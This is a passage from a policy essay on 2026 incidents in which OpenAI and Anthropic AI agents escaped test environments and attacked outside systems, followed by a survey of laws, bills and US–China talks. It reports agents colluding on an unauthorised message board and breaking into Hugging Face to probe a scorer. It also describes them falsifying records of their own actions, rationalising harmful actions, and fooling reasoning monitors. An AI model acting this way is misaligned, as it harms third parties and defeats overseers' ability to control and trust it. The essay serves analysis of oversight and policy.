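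Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), comes closest to attaching a safety condition. It requires the AI that military and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A misaligned model would fail that standard even if nobody had tried to steal it. But The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that the memorandum also tells those agencies to protect advanced AI from foreign theft and to adopt it faster, which leaves less time for testing.

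## The 2026 breakouts of AI agents and the responses to them

In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to use AI that they could control. A month later, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also entered outside companies' systems. Until that summer, people who worried about misaligned models had relied mostly on staged tests for evidence, but now they could cite break-ins at real companies. If fear of spies had been drawing attention away from misalignment mainly because spies are easier to picture, attention should have shifted towards the models after July.

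### How the agents reached Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the problem began during training two months earlier. On 12 May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplies software packages. By the end of the month, some had also used that server to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both, but the leaders who handled the next stage didn't know about the notes or why they mattered.

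On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. The security team fixed a vulnerability, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt it, which also happened to wipe the notes. OpenAI then restarted its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

In the main test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. They then attacked OpenAI's own network and had taken over a research cluster by 19 July, when a security alert led staff to discover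 them.

### What the agents were after

Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Many were probably impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the flags. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the flags were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

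This is less sinister than a plot to escape, but it isn't very reassuring. The agents researched ways to edit the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. One agent recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents left the board because they considered the attack unethical, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

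OpenAI blames four habits: cheating for reward, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. It says that complicated cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model responsible. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI on this, because METR's investigators spent only six days at the company and did not examine the earlier training. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations to trace such behaviour to particular training runs.

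### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The prompts said that the tests had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out of it.

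Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic judged that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated.

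Anthropic withdrew that judgement in a later assessment, which also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from several points in the incident and given it stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they restarted the research model, it usually kept attacking, so it may originally have stopped by chance.

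Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those figures may not carry over to real systems, since the newer models acted only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The change of diagnosis matters because a company that had stopped at the first one could have fixed only the internet connection.

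### Security, alignment or both

The companies' remedies are better evidence of what they think went wrong than the labels they use. The table sorts the remedies by the effect they would have on a thief and on a misaligned agent.

| Remedy | What the companies did | Use against an outside thief | Use against a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Both companies strengthened their test environments and restricted internet access | Some | Contains the agent if the barriers hold |
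| Monitoring | Both watch agents' reasoning or actions and can stop a run | Some, if the thief hijacks an agent | Can catch harmful actions early |
| Moving staff | OpenAI moved people to security, safety and alignment | Depends on their work | Depends on their work |
| Pausing training | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release; Anthropic paused its riskier training environments | Little, except as time to improve defences | Gives time for repairs and tests |
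| Changing training | Both are teaching models to stop safely or removing tasks that invite cheating | None | Addresses a likely cause |
| Withholding a model | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | None | Limits where the model can do harm |

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security. That seems right for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if its partner had sealed the test environment. But a model that gave up when its task proved impossible would not have attacked anyone either, even with internet access. OpenAI had tested its own sandbox, and the agents still got out by combining unknown flaws, so isolation alone is a weak defence when a developer is measuring how well a model hacks.

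A model's behaviour also depends on the instructions and software around it. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when it added the system prompt and software it uses for ChatGPT. This large improvement took very little effort, but it may not be enough when a company runs many agents. To use invented numbers, if each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a message board, the company would expect about 20 boards. If the chance fell to 1 in 100,000, there would still be about an 18% chance that at least one agent would start a board, and at Hugging Face a single main board attracted most of the other agents.

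The best evidence that training contributed comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this sort of behaviour, but it doesn't prove that it did so in July. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

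Both companies have changed their training in response. OpenAI now rewards agents for recognising broken tasks and asking for help, and is teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. Anthropic had already frozen its training environments in April for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks or ways to cheat. It says people then wrongly dismissed some of the warnings, so flawed tasks stayed in use.

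Of the responses, OpenAI's decision to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra most clearly addresses misalignment. Reuters reported that the model was deceptive in tests and did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Better security for the weights would have fixed neither problem. Because OpenAI gave up a product, the decision is also stronger evidence of changed priorities than a blog post about alignment.

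### What defences against thieves were worth

Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security in April, before anyone had found the incidents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers out of model training. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It was worried about both well-resourced attackers and its own growing use of agents. Anthropic does not mention taking anyone off alignment research, so the effort seems to have displaced work on new products and some work on capabilities.

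Anthropic says this effort left out evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The omission is easy to understand if the main worry is theft, because a company then puts its strongest protection around its most valuable files, and a test network of fictional companies contains nothing worth stealing. But an agent with hacking skills is dangerous wherever it has a route out, so developers need some of their strictest containment where they test the most dangerous abilities with the usual safeguards switched off.

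Limits on outgoing data would not have helped much either. They slow the copying of huge files, but commands for attacking a server can fit in a few kilobytes. The location of the weights was also not the problem. According to Anthropic's July account, Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents disclosed then. OpenAI's agents did their damage through tools, and OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights only afterwards.

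Ordinary security monitoring eventually caught OpenAI's agents by flagging their unusual use of credentials, much as the British institute caught its runaway agents by their data transfers. But the alert at OpenAI came eight days after the agents began running code at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not applied its better monitors, which read a model's reasoning, to these tests. It estimates that the current version of those monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

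Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tried some of its new ones on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because, like the model, they accepted its claims about a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which block attempts to escape or use unexpected internet access, caught the behaviour reliably, since detecting such attempts doesn't depend on what the model believes.

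Anthropic's older defences performed worse. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained that one incident went undetected for about three months. They saw no evidence that the company's own systems would ever have found it.

### From the rival to the model

Before the breakouts, Anthropic's public arguments were often about China. In its May 2026 paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic wrote that America's main task was to avoid squandering its advantage and stop making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. In June, Amodei put cyberattacks first in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and treated autonomous AI as a danger that might soon follow.

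By 12 September Amodei's emphasis had changed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities: AI now helps to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable, similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry. His opening list of risks includes loss of control, misuse and economic disruption, but not weight theft.

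Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. His proposal comes much closer to a plan for using that time than most arguments for a longer lead do.

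The breach was only one cause of the change. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". IFP, a Washington think tank, describes it as asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. That concern is broader than agents breaking into companies, and people could have held it without the breach. But the breach gave Amodei an example that didn't depend on a forecast. One of the outside investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot that might be the last.

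Amodei still worries about China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his view that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and notes that he wants to keep the restrictions on sales of advanced chips. He also says that a worldwide slowdown requires cooperation with China. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) points out that democracies can therefore slow down only as far as their lead allows.

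Under this argument, preventing theft allows more time for alignment. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra puts the American lead at six to nine months and says it might be about 18 without distillation. By his figures, ending distillation would add nine to 12 months to the lead, far more than one would expect from Epoch's estimate of seven months for the whole lag. Anthropic is a victim of distillation and has an interest in a high figure.

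Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape control while arguing for a lead over China. He asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. This objection is strong against using a lead to develop AI faster, but weaker against Amodei, who wants to use much of the lead to keep AI under control. His plan still depends on companies and governments slowing down when they could pull further ahead.

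His remarks about China may also make his third step harder. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Beijing might also have disliked a proposal without chip controls, but the controls made it easy for Beijing to dismiss his safety concern as a cover for containment.

### Trump's refusal and the voluntary accord

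Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Kumari quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Two months after agents had attacked a real company, the president was citing competition with China as his reason for not slowing down, which is direct evidence of displacement on the test of pace.

Concern about theft also continued. The security agencies issued their advisory on distillation four days before the essay came out. CEPA, another Washington think tank, reports that in August Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies published a letter against banning open weights, and rejected the charge that China's Kimi model was based on stolen material. Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents had broken into a month earlier, also signed the letter.

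Even so, the White House responded to the problem of uncontrolled models. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

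The accord became more specific on 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls that monitor alignment.
- By 31 January 2027, companies are to have minimum standards for these controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

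The alignment controls should ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That fairly describes what the agents did in July, so the incidents clearly affected what the government asked for. None of the milestones in CNA's account concerns foreign thieves. The requirement is also narrow, because a model could meet it while falsifying safety research, as long as it used only systems it had permission to use. The companies will hire their own auditors, and the accord gives the government no legal power to act on what the auditors find.

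The task force has another job that could conflict with this one. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the task force is led by the director of national intelligence and that Trump created it to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead in superintelligence. If an auditor recommended a long delay to a leading American model, the task force would have to weigh that advice against this goal. The government had therefore become more concerned about misalignment without obviously becoming less concerned about China, and competition with China still limited how far it would go to address misalignment.

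### Talks with Beijing

In late September, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the two sides to meet for the dialogue by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

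The Hugging Face case shows why a channel could be useful. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI admitted its part five days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. If the agents had entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials could have spent those days assuming that the United States had ordered the attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on how hard it would be to assure the other side that such an intrusion wasn't deliberate.

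A channel can provide that reassurance only if the governments agree on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks whether the term covers a stolen model or an AI-enabled intrusion. If it covers both, Washington could use the channel mainly to complain about theft. An espionage scandal at Nvidia also threatened to overshadow November's talks, though analysts did not expect it to block them.

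Trump's confidence about the American lead may have helped. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks it gives him more room to approve discussions with China. That fits Aschenbrenner's belief that the country in the lead can be more cautious, but talking is a much smaller concession than slowing down. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. IFP has a more modest proposal, that the two governments use the dialogue to write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.

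After the American and Chinese leaders met in China in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. The agreement would keep commanders responsible for their weapons, but OpenAI's agents were working on a nonmilitary research test. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it", and promised to oppose any global regulation that would control or stifle it.

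## Laws, orders and bills: duties about theft and duties about misalignment

Some laws already address misalignment, despite Trump's opposition to regulation. California requires AI developers to report certain losses of control, and the European Union requires them to assess that risk. American national security measures mostly don't cover misalignment, but many of them do little about stolen weights either, because they mainly deal with AI's hacking ability or the sale of chips. Since July 2026, members of Congress have proposed several bills about uncontrolled AI, though the bill closest to the security agencies doesn't address the problem.

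### What has taken effect and what is only proposed

A law about advanced AI must specify which models it covers. Several laws and bills use the number of arithmetic operations in training, a rough sign of how capable a model might be. Others use a particular ability or a company's revenue. The following measures have taken effect, although the government has since withdrawn one.

| Measure | What triggers a duty | Theft | Misalignment or loss of control | Who checks | Penalty |
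|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published plan for securing weights; report of a theft that injures someone | Report of a loss of control that injures someone, or of dangerous deception | State emergency office, attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code of practice (2025), under the AI Act | A model with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Security against outsiders and insiders | Loss of control is one of four dangers to assess | The EU's AI Office | Under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
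| US defence act for 2026 | Supplying AI to the Pentagon | Security framework for suppliers | A committee to plan for more advanced AI | Pentagon | Contract terms |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Advanced hacking ability | A policy aim without a duty | None | NSA | None |
| Commerce directive to Anthropic (June 2026, withdrawn) | Risk that foreign military intelligence gets the model | Foreigners' access to two models | None | Commerce Department | Penalties under export law |

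In early December 2026, all of the following were still bills.

| Bill | What triggers a duty | Theft | Misalignment or loss of control | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for bigger developers | Plan for securing weights; report of any theft | Report of any loss of control, or of dangerous deception | Commerce Department, auditors, licensed verifiers | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
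| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Over $100 million in training costs, plus a revenue test | Not its subject | Ability to shut the system down | Homeland Security Department | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Training with at least 10²⁵ operations | Not its subject | A pause, and a ban on superintelligence | A new Department of AI | Fines, up to 20 years in prison |
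| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | Releasing a covered model | Not among the dangers reviewed | Not among the dangers reviewed | NSA | Release generally waits until the developer follows NSA advice |
| Chip bills for the 2027 defence act | Selling advanced chips or the tools to make them | Diversion of chips, not weights | None | Commerce Department, Congress | Blocked sales |

### California and Europe already cover both problems

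SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This includes cases where the model evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks, including how they protect unreleased weights. They must also regularly tell the state about risks from models they use internally.

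SB 53 requires a developer to report a theft of weights or a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face break-in did neither, so it probably wouldn't have counted as a loss of control under the law. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, even if no one is hurt. The deception has to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents might have met the second condition when they looked for ways to edit the records of their own actions, since the test was about hacking, not deception.

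The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Its security rules count a model that copies itself out, or commits sabotage, as an insider threat. A company has five days to report a serious breach in which weights are taken, whether by a person or by the model. Unlike the draft SL5 standard, the code requires a separate assessment of loss of control, so a company can't satisfy it with good containment alone.

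Both texts date from 2025, so legislators were already thinking about misalignment before the breakouts of 2026. They were writing about catastrophic risk in general, and a list of ways that AI could kill many people naturally includes both theft and loss of control. Someone who starts by asking what a foreign enemy might do with American AI is much less likely to list both.

### An executive order about hacking

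Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes it American policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but it doesn't require any developer to guard its weights. Its only specific safeguards against leaks apply when a developer lets the government use a model.

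The order directs agencies to test models' hacking abilities in secret. The director of the NSA then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

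Testing a model's hacking ability helps show how hard it would be to confine, but not whether it will attack systems without being asked. The access period also comes shortly before release, and OpenAI's agents did their damage before the main model was released. The order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including through agents. That directive would be hard to apply to the July break-in, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

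Developers may feel pressure to take part anyway. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts. Conner (2026) goes further and calls the arrangement de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Agencies had 60 days to design the framework, but the government hadn't published it by mid-October. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether officials had added tests for misaligned behaviour after the July incidents.

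The 2026 defence authorisation act, which Trump signed in December 2025, is narrower, but it requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for its AI suppliers that covers theft, tampering and insider threats. It also sets up a committee to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists. The committee could consider loss of control, but planning is a much weaker duty than meeting a security standard.

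### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities.

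One of the legal grounds was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks this fear had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but its lawyers had never seen the government use that ground to restrict every foreigner in the world. The department had also long held that using software over the internet doesn't count as exporting it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

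On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the end of all the restrictions on 30 June. Lutnick said his department had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions after Anthropic works with government*).

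The directive does badly on the test of remedy. It barred foreigners from the models but let Anthropic's American staff keep using them, so a misaligned model could still have done harm. Until the exemption, it presumably also kept any foreign alignment researchers at Anthropic from studying Mythos 5. One month after the restrictions ended, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had published malicious software on the live internet during a test. The government had just spent weeks reviewing that model's risks, but its stated reason for the restrictions did not concern how the model behaved when nobody was misusing it.

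The episode showed that the government could get a leading model switched off almost immediately. Someone worried about misalignment might welcome this power, but would want clearer rules for using it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* criticized the government at the time for publishing neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said other models had them too. Without published reasons, other developers couldn't tell what they needed to fix.

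### What the FRONTIER Act would make developers report

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. It treats theft and misalignment as parts of the same problem. The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal
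- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of the model
- deception by the model to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Once a developer had good reason to believe that an incident had occurred, it would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts a theft or a loss of control as an incident even if no one is hurt. An online commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, therefore concludes that a developer would have to report any model that broke out of its testing sandbox. That reading seems reasonable, but the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company's lawyers could argue for a narrower one.

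The missing definition could determine whether the government hears about an incident early. OpenAI discovered the July attack around the 19th and admitted it publicly two days later, so a 72-hour deadline would have made little difference at that point. The deadline could have mattered much more in May, when an internal team saw the first signs that agents were misusing a package server. The government could have heard about the misuse more than a month before the attack, but only if the company had counted it as a loss of control rather than a server fault.

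The plan to cover misalignment in the bill predates the breakouts. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June already defined critical safety incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Much of the wording also closely matches SB 53. The July attack then made such a law seem more urgent.

### Audits, verifiers and emergency orders

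The FRONTIER Act would also give outsiders more power to check on developers. Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. The biggest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and would also cover models that the company uses only internally, including the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face.

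Verifiers would see unredacted records. The developer could set security rules for this access, but they could be no stricter than needed to protect its secrets. A developer could redact the public version of a report, but it would have to explain why and show the Commerce Department the original on request. This is a sensible way to protect algorithmic secrets without hiding evidence of misalignment from everyone. Outside researchers would still learn fairly little, because incident reports would stay confidential and Congress would get only an anonymized annual summary.

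Verifiers would get extensive access but apply a much weaker standard. A developer's safeguards would be good enough if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If a developer expected a model to produce $100 billion in benefits, the model would pass even with a 10% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, because the expected loss would be $50 billion. People who gain nothing from the model might reasonably object to bearing that risk. Verifiers can also estimate a model's sales much better than the chance that it is secretly misaligned.

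Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for ending it, which the June directive to Anthropic did not do publicly. These orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could presumably still use export law, as they did in June, if their stated reason was that a foreign army might get the model.

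The threshold for an emergency order is far higher than for a report. The danger has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that gradually corrupted a company's safety research might never cause one identifiable incident, even if it made a later disaster much more likely. The department might learn from a report that the model was deceptive and still be unable to stop the company from using it.

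Even this bill is more specific about theft than about misalignment. Every large developer's framework would have to describe the security that protects its weights from unauthorised "modification or transfer". That would cover a model copying out its own weights, but the July text has no similar requirement for sandboxes or for monitoring a model's behaviour. It needed containment language, which Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for in August because of the Hugging Face incident, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

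Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. The July version would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and it targets SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The new version would also narrow this provision to override only weaker state laws, so states could still set stricter rules on misalignment.

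### Bills that would have missed the break-in

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a press article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, connects the bill to that disclosure. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and could order a shutdown in an emergency. These duties concern control of AI systems and would apply whether or not foreign spies had ever attacked an AI company.

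However, the bill would not have covered the incident it followed. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents, which used an unreleased model, broke out during a test. Exempting contained tests makes sense, because developers shouldn't have to report every simulated disaster, but the exemption makes much less sense once agents attack real people's computers.

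The American AI Security Act has a similar gap. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, announced it in September, well after the break-in, and introduced it in November with the Republican Mike Lawler. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

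Unlike Trump's executive order, Gottheimer's bill would make the review compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed mandatory testing in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes their proposal, under which the Energy Department would evaluate powerful models before deployment. Gottheimer's bill would instead give the job to the NSA, an intelligence agency, and limit it to familiar national security dangers. The NSA would also receive information about a model's training and safety tests, so it might notice signs of misalignment, but the review wouldn't require it to look for them.

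The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. It would also ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that can destroy or disempower humanity. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause. Unless the bill makes an exception, this would also stop developers from retraining a model to correct its misbehaviour. The pause would not bind anyone who stole the model's weights.

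Security language in a bill can be helpful, depending on what the bill allows. In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta proposed an antitrust exemption for organisations that work together to reduce AI security risks, including by delay (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Companies that wanted to slow down together, as Amodei later suggested, would need something like it. The exemption would do much more for alignment if it also covered the risk of losing control of a model, not only the risk of attacks on one.

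### Politicians who back both kinds of measure

Rep. Gottheimer's record shows how concerns about theft and misalignment can combine. In June 2025 he and the leaders of the House committee on China introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. His office's announcement, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), says that the NSA would write a security playbook to defend American technology against foreign adversaries. The bill was about theft, but according to the text on Congress.wiki, the NSA would also have to study what AI companies' safety frameworks cover on security, and officials who read those frameworks would come across the sections on misalignment.

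By November 2026, Gottheimer was also listing accountability for rogue AI agents among the subjects for the next Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says his Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for using agents securely, with several layers of defence. His interest in foreign threats may still have shaped where he put the strongest powers, because his compulsory NSA review leaves out misalignment.

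Ro Khanna has addressed both weight theft and misalignment. He wrote to the AI companies about stolen weights and co-sponsored the superintelligence ban. Crowell & Moring cite news reports that he plans a Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Under the bill, company employees could face criminal penalties for deploying unauthorised systems or disabling safeguards. George Whitesides, who co-sponsored the AI Cyber Defense Act to stop distillation, now co-chairs a House caucus on AI safety with Moran and Don Beyer. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to respond both when AI systems malfunction and when someone compromises them.

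Worrying about China doesn't seem to have stopped these politicians from worrying about AI itself. They can sponsor any number of bills, but Congress has time to pass only a few, and in late 2026 the bills that moved fastest were about chips.

### The Nvidia affair and the defence act for 2027

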